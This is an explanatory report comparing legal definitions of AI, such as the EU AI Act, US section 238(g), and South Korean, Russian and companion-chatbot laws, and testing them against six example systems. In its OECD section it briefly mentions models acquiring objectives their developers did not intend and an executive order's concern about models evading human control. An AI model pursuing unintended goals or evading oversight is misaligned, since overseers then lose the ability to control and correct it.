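# Human-likeness, autonomy and compute in legal definitions of AI, and what they miss

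## What a legal definition of AI has to do

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the wording in a statute, executive order, contract or company policy that determines which machines the document covers. Some drafters have defined AI by comparing the machine with a human being. Others have used how independently it works, how much computation went into training it, what damage it could do, or who built it and for what use. No definition is generally accepted, and the choice matters because duties and rights attach to whatever the definition covers.

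A lawsuit between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, depends on such a choice. The evidence includes an expert's report prepared with software that simulates a road accident from data the expert types in, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia District Court sent ten questions about this to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It first asks whether the software is a "high-risk AI system" under the AI Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*. If it is, the provider must manage its risks continuously, test it before launch, keep event logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Almost none of these duties apply to the provider of a system that isn't high-risk.

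The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf". An expert witness is not a judge, so EU Law Radar concludes that, on a literal reading, the list doesn't cover the software. But the risks the Act cites are bias, error and opacity, and these are no smaller when an expert runs the program and the judge only reads the printout. The Court has disregarded a formal division of labour before. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a credit agency, it treated the agency's score as an automated decision in its own right where the lender "draws strongly on" it. The insurers' case was still pending in August 2026.

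The same Sofia court had already referred a dispute over unpaid phone bills to the EU Court of Justice. A phone company had sued a customer, who argued that the company's automatic fee calculation came under the AI Act's article on explaining decisions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025). The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), lists seventeen questions, including whether a judge may demand the source code. The Act grants a right to an explanation only for decisions based on certain AI systems, so the customer's argument depends first on whether the billing software is an AI system.

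In these cases, the definition of "AI system" determines which software the law covers, and the definition of "high-risk AI system" determines which of that software triggers heavier duties. New York City's Local Law 144 also uses a definition to set its scope. It requires employers there to commission a yearly independent bias audit of any "automated employment decision tool". The law firm Fisher Phillips summarises this as a computer-based tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, helps to make employment decisions, and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer whose software lacks any one of these three features owes no audit under that law. A numerical threshold can also trigger heavier duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, carries "systemic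 risk" once its training has used more than a set amount of computation.

A broad legal definition of AI may do little harm if the conditions that trigger obligations are narrow, since most of the systems it covers will then have very few obligations. Schuett read the 2021 draft of the AI Act this way in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. He called the draft's use of the term AI an "empty shell" because its scope was mainly determined by two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses.

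### What makes a definition good or bad

Schuett noticed that legal scholars often criticized definitions of AI as too broad or too vague without explaining why a definition must not be. So he derived six requirements for a legal definition from the higher-ranking law that binds legislators in the EU and the US, and from some rules of good drafting. He then assessed existing definitions against them, including those from computer scientists, the OECD (an intergovernmental body whose wording many governments have borrowed), the US Congress and the 2021 draft.

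| Requirement | What it demands | Where it comes from | Schuett's grade for existing definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusiveness | Leave out cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate | Proportionality | Fail |
| No under-inclusiveness | Take in every case that the rule ought to reach | Effectiveness | Fail, for some definitions |
| Precision | Make it clear whether a particular case falls inside | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) | Fail |
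| Understandability | Follow ordinary language, so that a non-expert can apply it at least in principle | Legal certainty, vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
| Practicability | Let people decide a case with little effort, from information they usually have | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexibility | Accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice | Pass |

A legal definition of AI can be too broad and too narrow at once. If AI means a machine that achieves goals, the definition covers many harmless programs. It also excludes the machines a regulator would most want to cover, such as a self-driving car that does not achieve its goal because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians.

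A vague statute can be unconstitutional in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett thinks many definitions of AI come close to being that vague, since they compare the machine to human intelligence, which nobody has managed to define either. A definition also has to be practical to apply. The Turing test, in which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's, is easy to understand, but a court can hardly stage one every time a party disputes whether a product is AI.

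Guidance meant to clarify a definition can make it less clear. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that "machine-based" refers to processors, memory, storage, code and operating systems, which describes any computer. The guidelines also exclude some programs, including, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a telecommunications program that optimises bandwidth allocation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects that the guidelines treat many years of use as one sign that a method is too basic to count, and that another exclusion depends on how well the system performs. A developer could therefore understand her own program's code completely and still not know whether it was AI, because the answer would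 depend partly on the history of the technique.

One objection to these strict requirements is that many laws use imprecise words and courts still manage to apply them. Schuett replies that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is an especially vague term. He adds that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve it, since their case law would have to meet the same six requirements. The second reply seems weaker, because common-law courts routinely build up a term's meaning case by case. Schuett, who comes from a civil-law country, grants that his preference for not leaving the matter to judges is partly a product of legal tradition. He also says that his grades are subjective. He proposes defining a law's scope by the specific risks it is meant to reduce.

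Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article in the Wayne Law Review, is more tolerant of error. He doubts that any definition will fit perfectly, so he would have legislators choose which kind of error to accept. For autonomous weapons he prefers a definition that is too wide, because the worst outcome is a developer who designs a system to avoid the rule. For telemarketing he prefers one that is too narrow, since a few extra sales calls do less harm than burdening every maker of a mobile app. He sees a similar trade-off between vague and specific wording. Specific wording gives developers a clear rule but becomes outdated. A law on abusive images that named generative adversarial networks, a common way of making images in 2018, would not cover the diffusion models that had overtaken them by 2024.

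Schuett's and Weitzel's positions are closer than they appear. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive when it covers more than the rule's purpose requires, so a definition can only be too broad for a particular rule. The same wording might work well in a weapons treaty and badly in a consumer statute.

### What one hundred texts say

Most of Weitzel's article surveys the definitions of AI that governments have written. He gathered one hundred documents from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, using news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches. Eighteen came from international bodies or multiparty agreements and fifteen from the United States. He coded the definitions by hand, word by word, and grouped similar ideas together, so that "learning" and "adapting" count as one element. He does not present the collection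 as comprehensive. He looked for texts that governments had enacted or adopted, but his appendix also lists bills, such as Canada's C-27, and a Kenyan draft strategy.

Thirty-two of the hundred documents contain no definition of AI, which is the "third" in Weitzel's summary. This figure is easy to misread because it counts documents, and some jurisdictions appear several times. China alone has six entries, none of which defines the term. The figure also combines binding rules with political statements such as the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety. A declaration that imposes no duties can do without a definition, but a binding regulation without one leaves whoever enforces it to decide what counts as AI, which may be the intention.

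Among the texts that define AI, the most common element is autonomy or decision-making, which appears in fifty-four. Forty-eight specify what AI runs on, usually a machine or an "engineered" system, and forty-six mention learning. Thirty-six refer to a machine's likeness to human thought, behaviour or performance, and thirty-one mention inference or reasoning. Most definitions combine several of these elements.

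Weitzel finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI in wording that would include a dollar-store calculator. "Engineered," for example, means designed and built on scientific principles, so a definition that uses the word covers a wristwatch unless another element narrows it. The quarter is less well supported than the thirty-two. Weitzel doesn't list the jurisdictions behind it, and his example changes from a sundial in the abstract to a calculator in the introduction. The change matters because a definition limited to computers excludes every sundial but might still admit a calculator. The figure is best taken as one careful reader's estimate that very loose wording is common.

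### The machines themselves

A *model* is a trained mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the data well enough. The result is a file that does nothing until a program runs it.

An *AI system* is a working product made up of one or more models and the software, tools and permissions around them. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-4 is one of the models that have run inside it. Statutes define "AI system" in their own ways, but Weitzel found that none of the texts he surveyed defines the word "system".

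A *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent. It gives the model a task, carries out the action the model's output calls for, such as running code or opening a web page, feeds the result back in, and repeats. It also stores notes so that earlier work is available at later steps. The model and its scaffold together make a *tool-using agent*, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by running code, browsing or operating other software. One product can use a model in a chat window while another uses the same model in an agent.

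A *narrow optimiser* is a system that searches for the best result on one kind of problem and has no general or humanlike abilities. For example, a program that finds the cheapest set of delivery routes may do that job better than any human dispatcher and be unable to do anything else.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Laws that use training compute usually set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to reach 10^26.

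### Six test systems

The easiest way to compare definitions is to apply each one to the same machines. These six machines differ in generality, human-likeness, training compute and what they can do in the world.

1. A general model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It writes prose, answers exam questions and produces code. Until somebody builds a product around it, it is only a model.

2. A tool-using agent built on a model below that line. Its model took less computation to train, but the scaffold lets it browse, run programs and keep working on a task for hours.

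3. A biological design model. Given a property that a scientist wants, it proposes protein or DNA sequences that might have it. It learned from biological sequences and cannot hold a conversation.

4. A program that plans or plays by search. It works through possible moves or schedules, scores where each one leads and picks the best. In a classical chess program people wrote the scoring rule by hand, whereas AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, combined search with a model that it had trained by playing against itself.

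5. A content-ranking system. Netflix has one, which predicts what a viewer will enjoy and arranges the screen accordingly. Any single recommendation is trivial, but the system makes them for millions of people every day.

6. A pocket calculator. It does arithmetic, and no rule about AI has a reason to cover it, which makes it the check on over-inclusion.

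## The case for comparing machines with people

A *human comparison* is a definition that measures a machine by its likeness to human thought, behaviour or performance. Weitzel found one in just over half of the texts that define AI. Legislators took the idea from computer science, where it predates the term "artificial intelligence".

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought was too vague to discuss usefully. He described the test as a game, and recognized that a machine might lose it despite doing something that deserves to be called thinking, because what it does is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it doesn't matter if some machine does manage to win. On his account, winning is good evidence of intelligence, but losing is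 only weak evidence against it.

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which gave the field its name, described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This standard is looser than Turing's, because a winning chess program meets it even though nobody would mistake the program for a person in conversation. Legal definitions draw on both ideas, with some based on resemblance to a person and others on doing work that would require a person's intelligence.

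### From the Turing test to the US defence act

The U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a bill to set up a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce on AI, defined AI with a list. The list included systems that "think like humans", systems that "act like humans", such as those able to pass the Turing test, and systems that "act rationally". These phrases match three of the four headings under which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions of AI in the field's best-known textbook, leaving out only thinking rationally.

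The bill also made AI a matter of degree. "In general, the more human-like the system within the context of its tasks", the more it could be said to use AI. A sliding scale does little harm in a bill that only creates a committee, especially if the committee can revise the definitions. It would be a poor basis for a legal duty, because an employer needs a yes or no answer on whether an audit is required. The bill died after it was referred to a Senate committee, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan (2017).

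Congress kept much of the wording in section 238(g) of the US defence act for fiscal 2019, which is named after Senator John S. McCain and became law in August 2018. It dropped the sliding scale and the Turing test and arranged the rest in five parts. *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Dalton's entry in a 2026 Aspen Digital collection on AI definitions, reprints all five in full.

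| Limb | What it covers | Does it compare the machine with humans? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system that works in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience | No. People come in only as supervisors |
| 2 | A system that "solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action" | Yes, through the task |
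| 3 | A system meant to "think or act like a human", with neural networks and cognitive architectures as examples | Yes, through resemblance |
| 4 | A set of techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task" | Only by implication |
| 5 | A system "designed to act rationally", including software agents and robots that achieve goals | No |

The list opens with "includes", and a system needs to fit only one limb. This matters most for machines that do a job well but not in the way a human would. A classical chess program isn't designed to think like a human and doesn't act like one outside the game, so limb 3 would exclude it. But it picks the action that best serves its goal, which is what "act rationally" means in Russell and Norvig's scheme, so limb 5 covers it. A statute that kept only the "think or act like a human" limb would exclude that program and most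 other narrow optimisers.

Limb 3 oddly lists neural networks as examples of systems designed to think or act like a human. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple connected units, and its inventors took inspiration from the brain. Engineers now use such networks to predict the weather and the shapes of proteins, without trying to imitate people. Read literally, limb 3 treats all neural networks as humanlike because the brain inspired their design.

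The definition still governs the Defense Department's AI programmes. Dalton credits it with helping the department set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, track its spending on AI and justify a larger budget. It also became a template for later federal definitions, and Congress referred to it in laws for civilian agencies, including the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. In June 2026 Representative Harrigan offered an amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), that would keep the wording, move it to a new subsection and add a separate definition of artificial general intelligence.

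Dalton's main objection is that limb 4 is too broad. He thinks it could cover recommendation algorithms, basic statistical models and programs that follow hand-written rules, and he warns of "AI washing", in which an office labels ordinary software as AI to win money or prestige. A broad definition is tolerable for a department that wants to know everything it spends on AI, but Dalton considers the same wording a problem in regulations, which need more precision. Congress may not have meant the list to be final, since section 238 also required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

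### Statutes built on human abilities

Several newer statutes compare AI with people in the first line of the definition. South Korea's AI Basic Act defines AI as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", with learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding of language as examples. This wording is from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The act took effect in January 2026 with a one-year grace period, according to *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance* (Chung, 2026).

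The Act separately defines an "AI system" as an AI-based system that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with some degree of autonomy and adaptability. The law firm guide DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes the AI system as the "principal subject of regulation". Because the system must be "AI-based", a product has to both carry out a human intellectual ability and infer its results with some autonomy. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the US technology think tank ITIF, criticizes this definition as still too wide and urges the National Assembly to narrow it to systems that create new problems for governance.

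Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, has the same two steps as South Korea's and nearly the same words. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government portal's translation, defines AI as "the electronic execution of human intellectual capabilities", with examples that match South Korea's. It then defines an AI system by its autonomy, its ability to adapt and its inferences from inputs.

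Japan's Act of June 2025 covers technology that can substitute for human intellectual abilities in cognition, inference and judgement. The government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), words this slightly the wrong way round, so that intellectual abilities substitute for human cognition. The parallel Japanese text is clearer. The definition is very broad, but this does little harm because the Act mostly promotes AI. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, and citizens should try to deepen their understanding of the technology.

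The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025) adds a standard of performance. It defines AI as an ability to imitate human cognitive functions, with results "comparable to or superior to" those of human intellectual activity. Taken literally, this excludes machines that work badly. A face-recognition program that makes more mistakes than a human guard would fall outside the definition, even though its mistakes are the reason to regulate it. The law partly addresses this problem by letting the responsible ministry approve criteria for deciding which products are AI systems, but officials may have to settle the hard cases with little help from the definition.

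The Kazakh wording closely resembles a definition in Russia's national AI strategy, which was issued by presidential decree and translated by CSET. Russia's president later signed a statute on AI in July 2026, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported, and its main provisions took effect in September. The statute applies only to "large foundation models". According to Pepeliaev Group's law firm bulletin *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), these are programs "intended to perform intellectual tasks" at or above the level of human results. The word "intended" avoids the difficulty with the Kazakh definition, since a product that falls short of human results may still have been intended to match them.

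But the human comparison adds rather little to the Russian definition. According to Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a program must also learn from data, serve as a basis for other software, handle a wide range of tasks and contain at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their examples are ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Russia's YandexGPT. It's hard to think of a program that meets these other conditions but was not meant to match human results at something. The obligations apply even more narrowly, as most of them fall on developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories that require both a Russian-controlled developer and Russian-owned data centres inside Russia.

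### Why drafters keep coming back to it

The human comparison is easy to understand. A judge who has never trained a model knows roughly what judgment is and what it means to understand a sentence, but she would need an expert witness to tell her whether a program used "statistical inference" or had a "cognitive architecture". Of Schuett's six requirements, South Korea's wording best meets understandability. Khamidullina, writing about Kazakhstan's law, concedes that its definition is broad but thinks it is useful in practice for separating AI from other digital systems.

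A definition that compares machines with people also doesn't depend on any technique. The law on abusive images that Weitzel uses as an example went out of date because it named the method people then used to make them. South Korea's and Japan's definitions name no method, so they would cover both a 1980s medical program that ran on hand-written rules and a chatbot released last month. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* interprets Japan's non-technical wording as a choice for flexibility and longevity, and notes that Japan did not adopt the OECD definition that influenced the EU's.

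The best argument, though, is that people lose ways to question and correct a decision when a machine takes it over. A rejected borrower could once ask the loan officer for reasons. The bank could question, retrain or dismiss the officer, and a court could hear her evidence. The law on discrimination, negligence and fair procedure developed around decision-makers like her. When software does the officer's job, those arrangements stop working, however the software reaches its answer. Japan's verb, "substitute", describes this change directly. New York's law on hiring tools similarly covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion.

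This argument supports definitions based on the work a machine takes over, like the one in the Dartmouth proposal, but it gives no reason to require that the machine resemble a person. It is also weaker where no person ever did the work. A content-ranking system gets its influence from arranging a separate page for each of several million viewers, which no editor ever did, so it replaces human judgment only in a loose sense.

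### Where the likeness is the hazard

Some AI products are risky because they resemble people, and a definition that ignored human-likeness would miss the source of that risk. People form attachments to chatbots that talk like friends or partners. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm among the concerns, particularly for minors and older adults.

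California's SB 243 regulates the "companion chatbot". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines one as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and can meet a user's social needs, including by exhibiting "anthropomorphic features" and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. California's definition of AI doesn't mention people and covers any engineered or machine-based system that infers outputs from its inputs with some level of autonomy. Comparing the system with people narrows that large class to the products that might harm someone by seeming human.

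Most of the law's requirements took effect in January 2026, and annual reporting begins in July 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The law applies both to whoever built the chatbot and to whoever makes it available.

Its boundary is still uncertain. The statute excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations or productivity, among other things. But the test is whether a system is "capable of" meeting social needs, and most general chatbots are, even if they were built for something else. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. New York adopted a somewhat narrower definition earlier in 2025. It refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted, as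 Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. A developer can check the code for either ability, but it is harder to check whether a system is "human-like".

China had the same difficulty. Its draft rules of December 2025 covered AI products that communicate and think in ways similar to humans and "engage in emotional interaction with humans". Singer and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that the draft could be read as covering only companions or virtually all chatbots. Five agencies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) reports that the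 measures make providers liable for breaches. Providers must also assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The draft's phrase "think in ways similar to humans" was unfortunate. It is hard to show how a chatbot thinks, and a lonely user's attachment depends instead on how the chatbot seems to them, which is also what Turing's questioner was judging. Vietnam's law comes closer to addressing this impression, because it classes a system as "medium-risk" if it could confuse or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI.

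### What researchers mean by AI, and what policy documents mean

A human comparison is more doubtful for the rest of AI, and one piece of evidence against it comes from AI researchers. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) reports two 2019 surveys of researchers and compares their definitions with those in policy documents. It sorts all the definitions using Russell and Norvig's scheme, in which a "human" definition measures a system by how people think or behave, and an "ideal" one by whether it reasons correctly or achieves its goals.

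In their first survey, they asked 98 researchers whether each of six technologies was based on AI. Almost all (93%) said that Apple's voice assistant Siri was, and nobody said that binoculars were. Most also said yes to automated number-plate readers (80%) and software that compares booking photographs (74%). Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them, with 60% saying yes. Researchers can therefore agree on most cases without agreeing on a definition.

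Participants in the survey could also write their own definition. Only eighteen did, and thirteen of those definitions (72%) were of the ideal type. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the sample is small and the two coders initially agreed on just 56% of the classifications. The second survey provides stronger evidence. In it, 86 researchers chose among four ready-made definitions, one of each kind, and 65% chose the ideal one.

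To sample policy definitions of AI, Krafft and colleagues took forty English-language documents from an international inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Fifteen did not define AI. Of the definitions in the others, 57% emphasised a comparison with humans. As a check, the team searched for the word "human" and found it in 62% of the policy definitions, compared with 28% of the researchers' definitions.

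Searching for the word "human" also catches definitions that don't compare machines with people. Limb 1 of section 238(g) contains the word only because it mentions human oversight. The OECD definition, which Krafft and colleagues recommend to lawmakers as a better model, contains it in the phrase "human-defined objectives". The hand-coded figure of 57% is therefore a better guide. The documents came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments, so the study describes the policy papers that lawmakers read more than it describes statutes.

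Still, the gap is probably real, and it might matter. Krafft and colleagues argue that definitions based on human-likeness best fit hypothetical future machines and may draw attention away from systems already in use. Some of the same team had earlier found that city employees didn't class number-plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI or machine learning. A rule that relied on those employees to recognise AI would not have covered either, although 83% of the surveyed researchers thought oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI.

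Part of this argument is now dated, because machines that can hold a long, humanlike conversation were still mostly hypothetical in 2019 and are now common consumer products. The part about number-plate readers has held up better, since those machines are no more humanlike than they were in 2019.

The law should not necessarily adopt the definitions researchers prefer. Researchers want definitions that help them decide what to build, while legislators need one that identifies the products the law has a reason to cover. Still, the researchers' preference does show that an engineer may answer "is this like human thinking?" differently from "is this AI?"

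### Undefined intelligence and disappearing AI

Schuett objected that nobody has managed to define human intelligence, so a definition that relies on it explains one unclear term with another. Turing designed the imitation game to avoid this problem. South Korea and Vietnam also avoid part of it by listing particular abilities in their definitions. A court doesn't need a theory of intelligence to decide that a chatbot processes language, just as it doesn't need a theory of reason to apply the "reasonable person" standard in negligence.

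The lists help less with simple systems. A thermostat responds to temperature, but it is unclear whether that counts as perceiving. A tax program applies rules to facts, which would be reasoning if a clerk did it. Most borderline cases for an AI statute are simple programs of this kind, which do a small part of what people do with their minds. Schuett's objection therefore has considerable force against a general AI law but little against a rule on chatbots.

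Another objection is that people stop regarding a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore," McCarthy is said to have remarked, and Krafft and colleagues also quote a 1971 description of AI as a collective name for problems that computers couldn't yet solve properly. If judges shared this habit, a statute's scope would shrink without being amended, and the most widely used systems would be the most likely to fall outside it. The European Commission's guidelines already do something similar when they treat a method's long use as a reason not to count it as AI.

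A court could avoid this by interpreting the statute literally. South Korea's wording refers to human intellectual abilities, and a police officer uses perception to read a number plate, even if the task is now routine for a camera. But a literal interpretation would also cover software that only does arithmetic. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations, and they used their minds to do them. The court therefore has to choose between a fixed meaning of "human intellectual abilities", which brings in very simple software, and one that follows ordinary usage, which gradually excludes systems as people get used to them.

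### The six test systems

In the table, the South Korean and Vietnamese column applies only their definition of AI, without the further conditions for an "AI system".

| Test system | Human abilities (South Korea, Vietnam) | Section 238(g) | Russia's large foundation models | Companion-chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General model above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, until somebody builds a companion from it |
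| 2. Tool-using agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its model meets the conditions | Only if it can also serve as a companion |
| 3. Biological design model | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Search program | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Content-ranking system | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Pocket calculator | Arguable | Arguable | No | No |

The general model and the agent easily meet a definition based on comparison with people, since both use language and produce work that people would otherwise do. But a small chatbot meets it too, since it also exercises human intellectual abilities. A legislature that wanted to single out the most powerful systems would therefore need a further condition.

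The biological design model is harder to classify. Scientists design proteins using judgment and much trial and error, but no person can write down a suitable sequence from a desired property alone. The model's developer could therefore argue that it implements no human ability. A regulator could answer that the model learned from data, and that learning is the first ability on the South Korean list. Section 238(g) avoids this dispute because learning from experience is enough to satisfy limb 1. Russia's law excludes the model because it is too specialised.

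Whether the search program counts as AI depends largely on the version. AlphaZero learned by playing and contains a neural network, so several limbs of section 238(g) cover it. The classical chess program did not learn, so it could qualify only under limb 5. Under the South Korean wording, it counts only if scoring positions amounts to reasoning or judgment, and reasonable judges could disagree about that.

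The content-ranking system learns from what viewers watch and does some of an editor's work, so it probably qualifies as AI in South Korea and Vietnam. It doesn't qualify in Russia. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's note, gives website recommendation systems as an example of what the Russian law doesn't cover.

A calculator should not count as AI under any of the definitions, but only the Russian and companion-chatbot definitions clearly exclude it. Under section 238(g), its maker could argue that limb 4 covers techniques that "approximate" a cognitive task, whereas a calculator usually gives the exact answer. That would be a strange reason to exclude it, because a less accurate calculator would then be more likely to qualify as AI.

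## The case for autonomy and inference

A legal definition can also describe what a machine does, without comparing it with a person. Here, an AI system takes in some input, infers from it what to produce, and produces something that can affect its surroundings. The OECD adopted the most influential version in May 2019. Its member countries approved a revised text in November 2023 (OECD, 2024). *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) notes that the 2019 text leaves out the word "intelligence", which seems to reflect how hard the word is to define. An expert group advising the European Commission had used the word, defining AI as systems that display "intelligent behaviour".

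This approach works well for machines that do things no person does, such as the biological design model, because the OECD's wording doesn't depend on whether a person could do the job.

Inference also affects who can explain a machine's output. In ordinary software a programmer writes each rule, so somebody can read and explain it. A spam filter that learns from labelled emails derives its own rules. Trincado Castán describes one that might sensibly count the word "click" against an email, but might also give weight to "visit" or "will" for reasons nobody can explain. If a bank turns someone down for a loan because of a rule like that, neither the bank nor the developer may be able to tell her why. Whether a machine derived its own rules is therefore a fairly good guide to whether existing law will be hard to apply to it.

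### "Human-defined" and "explicit or implicit" objectives

The OECD published its reasons for each change it made in 2023.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | The OECD's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers program some objectives directly, while others come from rules or from learning |
| No mention of input | "infers, from the input it receives" | Input matters, and it can be rules or data, from people or machines |
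| "predictions, recommendations or decisions" | Adds "content" | Generative AI should clearly count |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | The old phrase could describe one system whose autonomy changes over time, and some systems keep learning after release |

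The first change matters most. The OECD's example is ChatGPT, whose objectives no programmer wrote into its code. It acquired them partly by learning to imitate human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The developers chose the text and instructed the raters, but training determines the model's objectives, which could differ from what the developers wanted. The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits worst for systems pursuing something nobody chose, which are the systems regulators have most reason to worry about.

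The gap is smaller in practice. The 2019 text requires only that a system "can" produce outputs for objectives that people define, and ChatGPT can, since every user request sets it one. A model that had picked up an unwanted goal in training would normally still be able to carry out the tasks people gave it, so it would also qualify. The older phrase describes modern systems badly, but it would exclude only a machine that pursued its own goals and nothing else.

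The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) still includes "human-defined objectives" at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), because Congress borrowed the OECD's 2019 wording for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Congress left out the OECD's reference to autonomy and added a sentence that closely follows a 2019 description by the OECD's own group of AI experts. Under that sentence, AI systems perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to come up with options for information or action.

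President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted this definition by reference in October 2023, weeks before the OECD replaced the wording it came from. The order thus defined AI by objectives that humans set, yet the dangers it listed included a model that allows "the evasion of human control or oversight". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the revocation did not change the statute.

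### How the EU reached Article 3(1)

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, defined an AI system as software that could generate outputs for human-defined objectives and was built with a technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three groups of techniques: (a) machine learning, (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and (c) "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

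The third group caused most of the problems. Glauner (2021), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, pointed out that calculating a mean is a statistical procedure, so any program that took an average would count as AI under the draft. He had said much the same to a joint session of French and German parliamentary committees. His claim that "unforeseeable risks" would arise for every company is harder to accept, since most of the draft's duties applied only to high-risk uses.

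According to Trincado Castán, others favoured a broad definition and argued that an automated decision can harm someone whatever technique produces it, and a few suggested renaming the law a "Software Act". Their opponents wanted to spare the makers of ordinary programs from having to comply. Estimates of the cost of compliance ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000, although these figures are disputed.

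The narrowest proposal, from the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, would have dropped logic- and knowledge-based systems as well. One such system was MYCIN, a medical program from 1972 that made diagnoses from blood tests by applying rules taken from doctors. Because people supplied the rules, MYCIN could explain its conclusions, so the worry about unexplained rules hardly applies to it. One research group answered that good explanations are also risky, because a user may follow wrong advice when the reasons sound plausible.

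Any list of techniques also gives developers a reason to use unlisted ones. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the annex in November 2022 but named groups (a) and (b) in the definition. It then moved much of group (c) into the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. In June 2023 the Parliament removed the techniques altogether and used "explicit or implicit objectives", five months before the OECD's members approved the same phrase. The Parliament wanted to match the work of international organisations, and the OECD wanted its update to match the EU's definition, so each seems to have been following the other.

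The final Act, adopted in June 2024, has no annex of techniques. Its Article 3(1) is close to the OECD's 2023 text.

### The seven elements

The European Commission's guidelines, formally adopted in July 2025 as C(2025) 5053, divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. Some of these elements narrow the definition much more than others.

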